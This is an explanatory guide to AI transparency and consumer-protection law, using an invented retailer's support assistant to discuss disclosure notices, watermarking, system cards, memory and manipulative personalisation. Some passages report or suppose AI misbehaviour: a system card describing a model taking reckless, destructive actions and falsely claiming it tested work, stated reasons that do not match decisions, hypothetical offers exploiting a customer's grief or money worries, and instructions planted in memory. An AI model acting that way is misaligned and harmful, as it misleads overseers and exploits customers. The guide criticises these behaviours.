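In California, the message shown every three hours must also tell the young user to take a break. An injured user can claim actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. Operators must keep a protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm and publish its details. From July 2027, they must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

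Late amendments made SB 243 less strict. According to a California Legislature bill analysis, they limited the three-hour reminders to users whom operators know to be minors and replaced outside audits with self-reporting, and the bill lost some support as a result.

The reminder has two weaknesses even for teenagers. It applies to continuing interactions, so a teenager who talks to a companion for two hours every evening could spend 14 hours a week with it and never see a reminder. It also depends on the operator knowing the user's age, which gives a company that doesn't want to send reminders a reason to avoid finding out how old its users are.

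Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported in September that Governor Gavin Newsom had signed a set of bills to protect children online, including limits on chatbot sessions. Companies with young users in California now have duties beyond the reminders required by SB 243.

The invented assistant is probably outside SB 243, but the exemption depends on the word "only". Before the bill passed, the law firm Crowell & Moring warned that the draft could cover business chatbots that people can also use for companionship. The retailer's assistant already remembers customers between conversations. If the marketing team had it ask customers about their evenings to bring them back more often, the retailer would have a much weaker case for the exemption.

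### Marking and labelling generated content

Article 50 has separate rules for content that AI produces. Providers must mark generated text, images, audio and video so that software can recognise them as AI-generated, and must provide a way to detect the marks. Deployers must visibly label certain kinds of content. Older systems had until 2 December 2026 to start marking, but this extension never applied to chatbot notices.

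The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), published in June, generally calls for two layers of marking on images, videos and documents such as PDFs. The first is metadata, a digitally signed record attached to the file. The second is a watermark, a pattern in the content that people cannot perceive. They complement each other because a screenshot loses the metadata but may keep the watermark.

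Plain text in a chat cannot carry metadata, so a watermark is enough. The software typically creates one by slightly favouring some words over others, in a pattern that a detector can find if the text is long enough. The code therefore exempts text of fewer than 200 tokens (the word fragments that models process), or roughly 150 English words, so most of the assistant's replies would need no watermark. Longer replies do need one, although detection is less reliable for them than for very long texts. Providers may restrict the detection tool to verified experts, so a customer may be unable to check a letter herself.

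The retailer can use its model supplier's watermark but remains responsible for the result. The European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories of the providers' part of the code. The retailer should test finished files, because its own software might strip the marks when it compresses an image or creates a PDF. AI-written summaries need a mark, unlike spelling corrections and translations.

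Deployers are responsible for visible labels, which apply to two kinds of content. One is deep fakes, which can include product images. Under the guidelines, an AI-generated picture that makes a kettle look better than the real one can be a deep fake. A photograph of the real kettle in front of an AI-generated kitchen usually isn't, as long as it does not mislead buyers about the product.

The other is text that informs the public about matters of public interest. This excludes ordinary product descriptions but may include claims about health, consumer safety or sustainability. If the assistant drafts a public warning that a kettle model can overheat, the retailer must label the text as AI-generated. The label is not required if a person has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and a named person or organisation also holds editorial responsibility.

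The exception applies only if someone with relevant knowledge examines the substance of the text and at least checks the facts; correcting the spelling is not enough. It no longer applies if AI makes a substantive change after the editor signs off. For the kettle warning, a product safety specialist could check the model numbers and the advice, and the software would then lock the text. Signatories to the code don't have to document each review, only the policy and the people and resources behind it. The retailer should keep a short record of each review anyway, because under the guidelines an editorial policy alone does not prove that anyone reviewed a text.

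Labels must show the letters "AI" prominently and be visible without a click. On a picture, the top right corner is one suitable place. A video needs the label at the start and again after advertising breaks. The EU offers free icons, and Dignited's *EU AI Act Now Requires Visible Labels on Deepfakes and AI-Generated Content* reports that versions with clear text did better in user tests than icons alone. "AI generated" is therefore probably a better choice than "AI" on its own.

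About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July. Regulators will mainly check whether signatories follow it, while other companies have to show that their own methods are adequate, for instance by comparing them with the code. The code covers generated content, not the duty to tell people they are talking to AI, so signing it doesn't show that a chat greeting meets that duty.

The maximum fine for breaching any of these duties is 15 million euros or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so a retailer with a turnover of 800 million euros could pay up to 24 million. The lower figure applies to small and medium-sized companies, so a start-up with a turnover of 4 million euros could pay at most 120,000. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the authorities.

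### What disclosure changes

Telling people they are dealing with AI can greatly change their behaviour. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to sales calls from chatbots or human workers. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as much as proficient workers. When they identified themselves at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80%. Customers became curt and thought the chatbot less knowledgeable and empathetic, although it was just as competent. The calls predate today's chatbots by years, and the effect was weaker among people with experience of AI, so the drop might well be smaller now.

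That result gives companies a commercial motive to hide the notice. Disclosing later in the call also reduced the loss, but Article 50 requires that people know from the first interaction. The support assistant isn't mainly a sales tool, so its notice would probably affect staff workload more than sales. If the notice led customers to ask for a person in an extra 3% of the 10,000 daily requests, employees would have 300 more conversations a day. At three minutes each, that is 15 hours of work, which would take three more people working six hours a day. The retailer should budget for them and not let a team choose the wording that produces the fewest requests for staff.

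Disclosure does much less to protect people from persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. Some were told that an AI had written the message, some that a human expert had, and others saw no label. The messages moved opinions by nearly 10 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although almost everyone who saw one believed it. A shop therefore cannot defend a manipulative offer by saying the customer knew an AI had made it.

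Labels can also make people doubt accurate information. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) found that an AI label lowered belief in headlines whether they were true or false. The effect was a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. The Greek teachers who reviewed exam grades did almost the opposite, correcting an overly harsh grade less when they thought it came from AI. A notice tells people what they are dealing with, but these experiments give little reason to expect it to make them trust the system to the right degree.

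A common objection to reminders is that people stop seeing them. The Commission accepts this and wants notices to fit the context to avoid "banner blindness". Testers' attention also faded in the Claude Code experiment, and although they were approving commands rather than reading notices, this is a good reason not to interrupt every message. An unobtrusive label that stays on screen, with a few reminders at important moments, takes less of the customer's attention than constant interruptions.

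Reminders also do little for people who already know they are talking to software. Many users of companion chatbots know this and become attached anyway. For them, advice to take a break may be more useful than another statement that the chatbot isn't human.

The retailer can test whether its notice works by asking a random sample of customers, just after a conversation, whether they dealt with a person or an AI system. "Not sure" counts as a failure. If 340 out of 400 customers answer correctly, the notice reached 85% of customers, give or take about 3.5 percentage points. Customers would still be unaware in about 1,500 of the day's 10,000 conversations, and probably more, because people who answer surveys may also be more likely to read notices. Phone and chat results should be reported separately, since a good combined result could hide a phone greeting that most callers talk over.

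## Explaining how a product works to users and the public

A customer who knows that the assistant is a machine may still not know what it can do, what it has stored about her or why it refused her refund. One document that tried to answer every such question would be too long for her and still too vague for a regulator. The retailer can instead write separate documents, each based on what its readers can do with the information:

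| Reader | What they can do with the information | Document |
|---|---|---|
| A user of the assistant | Choose what to ask it, what to tell it and when to ask for a person | In-product explanation |
| A person affected by a decision | Correct a fact, contest the decision or accept it | Decision notice |
| A business that buys the system | Decide whether to use it, set it up safely and train staff | Instructions for use |
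| Regulators, journalists and the wider public | Compare products, ask questions or investigate | System card or register entry |

These groups overlap. The customer with the kettle was both a user and a person affected by a decision. If the assistant cancels a gift order, the person waiting for the gift may be affected without ever having used the assistant.

### In-product explanations

An in-product explanation should cover what the assistant can do, where it tends to fail, which data it uses and how to reach a person. The retailer could put this text behind a "How this works" link beside the chat's AI label:

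> The assistant can track orders, explain our returns policy and pay refunds of up to 200 euros. It sometimes mistakes a manufacturing fault for damage by the customer. If that happens, you can type "employee". The assistant uses your orders, this conversation and notes from earlier conversations. You can read and delete the notes here.

The warning about faults is more useful than the common line "AI can make mistakes", because a customer with a cracked kettle knows which answer to doubt. The link to the notes would have helped her most, but only if the linked page listed everything the assistant could use, including what it had inferred about her.

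Few people will open such a link unprompted. In BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity*, a study for the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, participants thought it more important to get information before or during an interaction when the stakes were higher, and they expected less for uses they considered low-risk. The retailer could therefore leave the full text behind the link and repeat the warning about faults whenever a customer reports a broken product.

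### Decision notices

A decision notice should state the decision, the facts and the rule behind it, the part AI played, and how to contest it, with a deadline and a date for the reply. If the assistant proposes refusing a 240-euro refund and an employee approves this, the customer might receive:

> We have refused your refund of 240 euros for the coffee machine. We delivered it on 2 September and you asked to return it on 20 October, 48 days later. You can return unwanted goods within 30 days. An AI system proposed this decision and an employee approved it. If a date is wrong, or if the machine is faulty, you can reply by 20 November and a different employee will check your case within five working days.

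She can check the two dates for an error, and she can see from the mention of a fault what would change the result. "Your request does not meet our policy" would give her nothing to check. The notice leaves out facts that did not affect the result, such as how long she has been a customer, because a long list would hide the reason she needs to challenge.

*Around the world in AI regulation*, by the UK legal charity Public Law Project, recommends that public bodies tell individuals when automation has played a part in a decision that affects them. It calls the UK's current rules too weak and hard to enforce. A retailer's refusals usually matter less than a decision about benefits, but its customers also need to know when automation has played a part.

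### Instructions for business customers

Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it properly. According to European Commission's *Article 13*, the systems must also come with clear and comprehensive instructions. The duty starts with the other postponed rules for high-risk systems. DATUREX's *Transparency and provision of information to deployers* summarises the main contents:

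- who the provider is;
- what the system is for;
- how accurate it is and where its performance is limited;
- which misuse the provider can foresee;
- what human oversight the system needs.

The support assistant is not high-risk, but the list is still a good template if the retailer licenses the assistant to another business, such as a furniture shop. A single figure such as "95% accurate" would not help that shop much, because the retailer may have measured it on other products, such as kettles. The retailer should say which products and languages it tested, and describe each known failure, how often it occurs and what to do about it. For example, it could write, "In 200 test photographs of damaged furniture, the assistant confused transport damage with assembly damage 30 times. Send these cases to an employee." The shop can then estimate that the assistant would get about 15% of such cases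 wrong, and plan its staffing.

VDE, a German electrical engineering association, advises providers to match the instructions to the deployer's technical knowledge and keep them up to date for as long as the system is in use. A small furniture shop may need screenshots of the settings, while a bank's engineers may want the full test results. The retailer should ask its own model supplier for the same information.

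### System cards

Developers of large models often publish a system card with each release. It describes what the model is for, how they tested it, what they found and which safeguards they added. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated 9 June, is a detailed example. Both products use the same underlying model. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while only a small number of trusted partners can use Mythos 5.

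The card covers dangerous capabilities, harmful requests, attacks on agents, and whether the model behaves as intended. Anthropic includes unflattering results, reporting that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal and that, in one case, it said it had tested work end to end when it had not. A retailer planning to let an agent pay refunds could test the agent for both behaviours.

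Anthropic also found that the model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did. It largely dealt with this by changing the instructions in its own Claude app. A company that builds on the model with different instructions would not get that fix, so it would have to test such conversations itself. Buyers also need the card for the version they are buying, as Anthropic published a new card on 1 September for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

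The retailer's own card could fit on two pages. It might name the model and its version, list the actions the assistant can take, and give the number of cases and the results for each test. It should also report the share of errors that reviewers catch, for example that they stopped 75% of the seeded errors in high-value refunds.

### Entries in a public register

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) gives public bodies a template for describing their algorithmic tools, and the government publishes the completed records in one place. An official quoted by Open Government Partnership says tier one of a record briefly describes what a tool does and why. Someone who only wants to know whether a tool affects her can stop there. Tier two covers technical details, data, risks and mitigations, and procurement.

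*How is AI being used in UK government?*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, mentions one entry for a tool that handles public enquiries on the website of Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's railway tracks. The support assistant does a similar job. As a private company, the retailer does not have to publish a record, but it could use the same two tiers on its website. Tier one might read "answers questions about orders and pays refunds of up to 200 euros, so that customers wait less". Tier two would name the model supplier, the data, the main risks and the limits on what the assistant can do.

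### How documents go stale

Suppose the retailer releases a new version of the assistant every week, and one release in ten changes something its documents describe. The chance that the documents are still correct after 13 weeks is 0.9^13, or about 25%. An annual review would leave them wrong for most of the year.

Documents can also become outdated without any change to the software. Legal Action Group's *Automated decision making risks to fairness* describes how outsiders struggled to obtain information about manual review in a public body, and how that information went out of date when the body changed an internal procedure. The retailer's standard refusal notice could become outdated in the same way if a manager moved reviewers from refunds to fraud cases but left in the words "an employee approved it".

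The best protection against outdated documents is to write each fact only once. If the help page takes the refund limit from the setting that controls payments, the two will always match. For everything else, each document needs a named owner, with a deputy for holidays. The release software can block a new version until the owner has updated the document or confirmed that it is still correct. Changes to staff procedures and the supplier's model should trigger the same check.

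A version history lets a customer or regulator find out what a document said on the day of a decision. Anthropic's June card starts with a dated list of changes. On 25 June, Anthropic corrected the summary's description of one risk from "low" to "very low" to match the main text. The 11 June entry records a change to the product itself. Anthropic altered a safeguard against using the model to develop competing AI, so that it now switches the user to another model. The first version of the card, as quoted by a reader on Hacker News' *System Card* page, had said that users would not be able to see this safeguard at work. The list of changes describes the new behaviour but doesn't mention that the old safeguard was invisible, so teams should also keep old versions available.

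### A change notice for the refund limit

Now suppose the retailer raises the assistant's refund limit from 200 to 300 euros. The help page, the instructions for the furniture shop and the public description all become wrong at once. The chat greeting stays correct because it mentions refunds without giving an amount. Besides updating the documents, the retailer could publish this notice:

> From 11 January 2027, our AI support assistant can pay refunds of up to 300 euros without an employee's approval. The previous limit was 200 euros. Employees still decide on larger refunds and check every refusal of a refund above 200 euros. The rules on who can get a refund have not changed. You can question a decision by typing "employee" in the chat. This is version 3.4 of the assistant. The head of support is responsible for this notice.

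Without the sentence about refusals, customers might assume that people no longer check anything below 300 euros. The furniture shop should receive the notice some weeks earlier, since it may want to keep the old limit. Reviewers need a longer version with the new daily cap for each customer. The retailer leaves that cap out of the public notice because it would help fraudsters more than customers.

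### How much AI developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of large general-purpose models on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The team asked developers for reports and collected public information on the six that did not supply one. Two researchers scored each indicator separately, agreed in 89.4% of cases and settled the rest by discussion. Developers could respond before the scores became final.

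The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies met about 27% of the indicators on how they build models, such as training data and computing power. They met 46% of those on the model and its release, and 49% of those on how people use the model and how the company manages that use. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. A model may have seen the test questions during training, so a retailer should also test the model on requests from its own customers.

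The average fell 17 points from 58 in 2024, but openness did not necessarily fall that much, because 55 of the 100 indicators were new, only nine were unchanged, and the researchers had deliberately made several stricter. Some companies did stop disclosing information. AI21 Labs, for example, published its energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74%.

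Scores rose by almost 10 points on average while companies were responding, so the index partly measures how much effort they put into answering. It also covers models that their makers have since replaced. A high score shows that a company has disclosed a lot, but not that its disclosures are true.

### How complete the UK register is

The government introduced the ATRS in November 2021, but for years few departments used it. Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them added in the previous 12 months, so only about six had appeared in the first two and a half years. The growth came after the government made records mandatory for central departments in 2024, which suggests that the requirement mattered more than the template. By the end of 2025, according to *Designing transparency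 for government AI*, departments had published records for all the relevant tools they had identified by that March, though this result excludes any tools they had missed.

*A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compared 8,368 records from registers around the world using 23 common fields. The 133 UK records were almost 100% complete in the fields the study found in that register. The US inventory had 21 of the 23 fields, but its records filled in only 55% of them on average. A short form is easier to complete, so these percentages do not show which register is more informative.

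The UK result probably covers mostly basic information. Das and Guha found a field for risks only in the Dutch and US registers, although tier two of the UK template also asks about risks. Their data may therefore omit much of tier two.

They also compared the UK register with a separate European collection that listed 135 British AI uses, but could match only six records. Some of the others may be the same tools under different names, and the two collections have different rules about what to include. Even so, neither collection alone is a reliable source for finding out which AI systems British public bodies use.

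### Trade secrets, security and unread documents

Companies object that disclosure helps competitors. That worry is reasonable for training methods, but nobody can copy the support assistant from a letter explaining that a return was 18 days late. The retailer can give business customers more sensitive details under a confidentiality agreement. One company told Wan and colleagues that such transparency was not appropriate for firms that sell to businesses, yet the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell to businesses. Their scores show that a commercial developer can disclose far more than most do, though they don't prove that other companies could do so without any disadvantage.

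Publishing some details would also help attackers or fraudsters. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* allows exemptions for this reason, as well as for commercial interests and law enforcement. The retailer could keep the formula for its fraud score secret, but a customer whose account it closes still needs facts she can dispute, such as "you reported three parcels missing in October". If the retailer leaves something out, it should say so and record the reason internally, so an auditor can check whether leaving it out was justified.

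A more common problem is that few people read the documents. The system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is 319 pages long, and even a reviewer who regularly reads system cards admits in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* to skipping parts of it. Other documents are hard to find at all. Since February 2025, Australian government bodies have had to publish statements about their use of AI. Region (2026) reported that a year later, researchers could not find statements for 30 bodies they thought the rule might cover, although the responsible agency considered some of them exempt.

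Public Law Project's *Securing meaningful transparency of public sector AI* (2024) recommends linking to the UK register wherever people encounter a tool. This would help people find a record before a decision, but they also have to understand it. The retailer could test understanding by giving 20 customers a decision notice and asking each to name the reason for the decision and the deadline for objecting. The public card needs fewer readers because one journalist or researcher can notice a weak test and alert everyone else, provided the card is detailed enough.

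### Explanations that do not match the decision

A clear explanation can be wrong about why the system acted, and people may rely on it more because it sounds convincing. Asking the assistant for its reasons does not solve this, because a language model can write a plausible reason that had little to do with its answer. In the June card, Anthropic reports that its model's awareness of being tested was "not always verbalized", so the model's written reasoning can also leave out relevant information.

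For simple rules, the retailer can avoid the problem by having ordinary software compare the dates and write the reason into the notice. Where the model makes a judgement, the team can test the stated reason by changing the fact it cites. For example, the team could take 100 refusals that the assistant explained by a late return, move each return date inside the 30 days and rerun the cases in a test copy. If the assistant still refuses 15 of them, lateness was not the full explanation in those cases. The team should also rerun the original cases unchanged, because the assistant's answers may sometimes vary by chance.

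The same method would have exposed the problem with the cracked kettle. Suppose the team runs that conversation 20 times with the memory note and 20 times without it, and the assistant offers the half-price voucher 16 times with the note and twice without. To give an accurate notice, the retailer would then have to tell the customer that she received a lower offer because she worries about money and tends to accept the first offer. The retailer could not defend that reason to her, so it would have to change how the assistant uses the note.

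## Setting limits on memory, targeting and advertising

The half-price voucher for the cracked kettle depended on a memory note. To prevent similar offers, the retailer has to decide what its assistant may remember about customers, how it may use that information, and whether anyone may pay to influence its recommendations.

### Where helpful personalisation ends

Suppose a customer writes that her father has died and that she needs black shoes for the funeral on Friday. The assistant remembers that she takes size 39 and shows her pairs in that size that can arrive by Thursday, which saves her time. It also offers her a membership at 12 euros a month, timing the offer for this moment because customers in distress refuse less often. Other customers see the same membership at the same price, but here the timing works because she is too distressed to think it over.

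The retailer could use most facts about a customer in either way:

| What the assistant knows | Helpful use | Manipulative use |
|---|---|---|
| She takes size 39 | Show only pairs in her size | Claim that one pair is left in her size when there are twenty |
| She has a funeral on Friday | Show which shoes will arrive in time | Time a membership offer to her grief |
| She buys printer ink every two months | Send the reminder she asked for | Wait until she has probably run out, then show only the dearest cartridge |
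| She has twice mistaken a monthly price for a yearly one | State the yearly total clearly | Show the monthly price and leave the total for the last screen |

The retailer therefore needs rules about how the assistant uses data as well as about the data itself. It can ask whether an offer would still work if the assistant explained the reason for it. Saying "I'm showing you these because you take a 39" would do the shop no harm, but saying "I'm offering you this now because you're grieving" would probably end the sale.

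That question doesn't settle every case, because a customer who urgently needs cash might knowingly accept half the refund for her kettle today rather than wait a week for the full amount. The retailer should therefore also compare how the assistant treats her with how it would treat a customer it knows nothing about, who would have received the full refund. A worse result is a warning sign, though the retailer may have a fair reason for it, such as refusing to leave parcels at an address where three have disappeared.

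Manipulation can also arise without anyone planning it. Suppose the marketing team lets software find the best moment for the membership offer, and 9% of grieving customers accept it, compared with 4% of customers in general. The software will learn to make the offer after words like "funeral". If 200 grieving customers see the offer each month, 18 will join, which is 10 more than at the general rate. The team would see the extra sales but no sign of a problem unless it checked what triggered the offers.

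### The law already in force

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique:

- aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
- leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made;
- causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

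Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts behaviour and causes or is likely to cause significant harm, but the system doesn't have to use a manipulative technique. The maximum fine for breaching either ban is 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower.

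The retailer's two bad offers probably don't breach these bans. Losing half the price of a kettle, or 12 euros a month, is unlikely to count as significant harm to one customer, although the Act's recitals mention harm that builds up over time. Article 5(1)(b) doesn't list grief, though losing a job might count as an economic situation, which it does list. An assistant that steered unemployed customers towards expensive credit would come much closer to a breach.

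The EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices is a more likely basis for a case, because it doesn't require significant harm. When authorities assess whether a practice is aggressive, they consider whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the customer's judgement. The retailer would struggle to deny knowing about the job loss when its memory store contained a note about it. A regulator would still have to show that the pressure was likely to change the customer's decision, and would need access to the note to do so.

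Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise materially impair their ability to decide freely. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the article applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that the 2005 directive or data protection law already covers. A shop that sells only its own goods is not an online platform, but it could become one if it let other sellers use its website.

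### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a regulation to replace the 2005 directive. It would keep the substance of the old rules and add new ones for digital markets. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, may still change the proposal. The rules would apply 12 months after the final law enters into force. Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Digitalregeln*, a collection of expert statements, cite a timetable under which the whole law would be binding by 2030 at the latest.

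These provisions matter most for the support assistant:

| Article | Proposed rule | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | No interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour | Covers every trader with an online interface |
| 12 | No advertising based on profiling if it targets minors or uses sensitive data such as health or religion | For minors, the trader must be reasonably certain of their age |
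| 13 | No personalised prices based on profiling that are reasonably likely to harm minors or vulnerable consumers | The trader must be reasonably certain that the person is a minor or vulnerable |
| 17 | Consumers can switch off addictive features | The features can be on by default for adults |
| 26 | Consumers choose which purchases an AI agent must ask them to confirm | Excludes financial services |

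Article 10 would close the gap that Article 25 of the Digital Services Act leaves for ordinary shops, and a list of practices that are always unfair would support it. Dolejš reports in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* that the list has 62 entries, ten of them dark patterns, such as creating a false impression of scarcity or presenting a refusal as the wrong choice. The false claim about the last pair in size 39 would clearly count as false scarcity. The Commission could add new dark patterns to the list without repeating the full legislative process.

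Articles 12 and 13 are narrower than they may seem. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog explains that traders would not have to process extra personal data to find out whether someone is a minor or vulnerable. This makes sense, because shops would otherwise have to investigate their customers' weaknesses to avoid exploiting them. But pricing software could learn to charge more to people who shop at three in the morning without the retailer classifying them as vulnerable, and the retailer could then say it did not know they were.

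In its impact assessment, the Commission favoured a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but Article 12 does not contain one. The membership offer timed to a funeral might fall outside Article 12, because grief is not in itself sensitive data under EU law. A regulator would then have to rely on Article 10 or the general rules on unfair practices, under which a "specific misfortune" can make someone vulnerable. For infringements that affect consumers across much of the EU, the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, or up to 48 million euros for a retailer with a turnover of 800 million.

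### Agents that buy for the customer

Suppose the retailer lets the assistant reorder printer ink. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), by lawyers at the firm William Fry, explains that Article 26 would cover a shop's own assistant as well as independent agents that buy from many shops. When a customer first used the feature, she would have to choose between three settings:

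1. She confirms every purchase.
2. She confirms only certain purchases, such as those above a price she sets.
3. The agent buys without asking.

She could change the setting at any time and would keep her normal consumer rights even under the third setting. If the agent has to ask, it must first give her the key information, which Dolejš says includes the price and the seller's identity.

A stricter rule would apply when the agent's provider is paid for proposing a purchase or has a conflict of interest. The agent would have to disclose this and get the customer's confirmation, even if she had chosen the third setting. According to Legal 500, an agent funded by subscriptions could act alone within its instructions, while one funded by commissions would have to stop and ask each time it proposed a contract with such a conflict. If an ink manufacturer paid the retailer for each cartridge the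 assistant reordered, the assistant would have to tell the customer about the payment and get her confirmation before buying that brand.

This rule is harder to apply to the retailer's own products, because a retailer always has an interest in selling them. If that interest counted as a conflict, the third setting would be useless in a retailer's own assistant. The retailer could avoid the problem by asking customers to confirm every purchase except repeat orders of an item they have already chosen, at or below the price they last paid.

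### Objections to the proposal

Critics of the proposal object most to Article 17, which covers autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks that reward daily use and some interactions with AI. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that an off switch leaves users to protect themselves from features that companies design to hold their attention. The Commission had considered switching these features off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly because it would disrupt business models and the consumer experience.

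In its defence, the Commission says that many adults like some of these features. *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that Commissioner Henna Virkkunen gave the example of streaks for exercise or language learning. That is a good reason to offer streaks, but people who want them could switch them on. The Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak fears that the choice will become another cookie banner, which people click away to reach the page. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred an opt-in, though this figure excludes everyone who opposed action.

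The retailer can act before the outcome is known. If its assistant keeps asking friendly questions after solving a customer's problem, the retailer can turn that behaviour off by default and offer it to the few customers who want it.

Other objections concern the proposal's scope. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, consider the proposal's title misleading because the law would also cover offline trade. They want the Commission to be able to update the entire list of banned practices, including those in physical shops. They welcome the idea that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable, but the proposal still distinguishes between average and vulnerable consumers. Domínguez de Olazábal points out that financial pressure, exhaustion or loneliness can change how anyone responds, and the customer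 who needed shoes for a funeral may have been an average consumer a week earlier.

Apple, Google, TikTok and others argued in the public consultation that the law is unnecessary because existing EU law already addresses these harms, according to the think tank EPC's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. They are partly right, since the 2005 directive probably covers the kettle voucher. Domínguez de Olazábal concedes that deceptive design is often already illegal, but notes that it spread anyway while regulators had to establish unfairness through complex legal assessments. A list of banned practices would make obvious cases quicker to prove, but it would help less with less obvious ones such as the voucher.

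### How an assistant's memory works

A language model does not normally learn from each conversation. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026) explains that the application around the model saves information and sends it to the model with the customer's later messages. The retailer can therefore inspect, limit and delete what the assistant remembers, as it could with any other customer database.

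**Extraction** is the choice of what to save. A customer may ask the assistant to remember something, or the model may save a remark unprompted because it could be useful later. Mistakes often start here. For example, if a customer buys men's shoes in size 45 as a present, the assistant may record 45 as her own size.

An application can store what it remembers about a user in a profile with fixed fields, such as "shoe size: 39", or in summaries that describe past conversations in a few sentences. It may also turn text into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that let software find passages with a similar meaning. Fixed fields are the easiest to control, because a profile without a field for money worries has no obvious place to store them.

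In **retrieval**, the software looks for stored notes that seem relevant to a new message and adds them to the text the model reads. A question about kettles could bring up a note about a job loss because both came from a conversation about prices.

**Deletion** is difficult because one remark may be stored in several places. If the customer deletes the note about her job, the same information may survive in a conversation summary, embeddings, backups and the original conversation, from which the assistant could extract it again. The information may also have led to a second note, such as "prefers cheap products". The retailer should record which notes came from which conversation so that it can delete them together. To test deletion, the team can save an invented fact for a test customer, delete it, search every data store for it and then ask the assistant questions that would reveal whether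 it can still access the fact.

Mistakes in memory are also a legal matter. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep personal data accurate and gives people a right to correct it. Loomba and Leong add that California's privacy law treats inferences used to profile a consumer as personal information, so a company can be as responsible for what its system infers about a customer as for what she told it. They also warn that an attacker could plant instructions in memory through a document or web page. The retailer can reduce this risk by letting the assistant save facts only from the customer's own messages and from order records, not from attachments.

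### What ChatGPT saved about 80 users

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines the memory of OpenAI's ChatGPT, using data that 80 regular users had requested under the GDPR and donated for research. The researchers found 2,050 memory entries from 65 of these users and traced each entry to the message that triggered it.

Users had explicitly asked for 4% of the entries. ChatGPT created the other 96% without being asked, which OpenAI's policy allows if the information might be useful later. The researchers identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "store", so they may have missed some phrased differently, but probably not enough to change the conclusion.

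A language model classified 28% of the entries as containing personal data under the GDPR, but it agreed with human annotators on only 74% of a sample of 100. The share that legally counts as personal data is probably much higher, because the GDPR covers any information relating to an identifiable person. Even "likes Nirvana" is personal data when it is stored in that person's account. The retailer should treat every memory note as personal data.

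More worryingly, 7% of entries contained data in the GDPR's specially protected categories, most often about health. More than half of the participants had at least one such entry, although OpenAI's documentation said that ChatGPT should not save sensitive information unless the user asked. If the retailer's assistant wrote 1,000 notes a day and 7% of them contained such data, it would save about 25,000 sensitive notes a year.

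The study also found psychological insights, which include ordinary preferences and goals, in 52% of entries. Of these entries, 73% recorded a desire of some kind and only 14% recorded an emotion. Still, one example described a user who had been feeling lonely despite having friends and family. A shop could exploit an entry like that even if it were accurate.

A model compared each entry with the user's full history and classified 77% as directly stated or fairly paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as having weak or no support. Some of the 9% may have come from uploaded files that the model did not have access to. Others were guesses, such as assuming that someone likes Nirvana because they asked for similar bands.

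These participants were experienced users, and nearly three-quarters were men, so the percentages may not hold for ChatGPT users in general. OpenAI has also changed the memory system since these conversations. The study is still a useful warning about what an assistant may save when the model selects what to remember.

Dash and colleagues also built a tool that rewrites a user's question before ChatGPT receives it. For example, it changes "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" to "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" More than 94% of the rewritten questions no longer linked the sensitive information to the user. The tool could help people who don't trust an assistant's memory, but a company that controls the memory can spare users the effort by not saving such facts.

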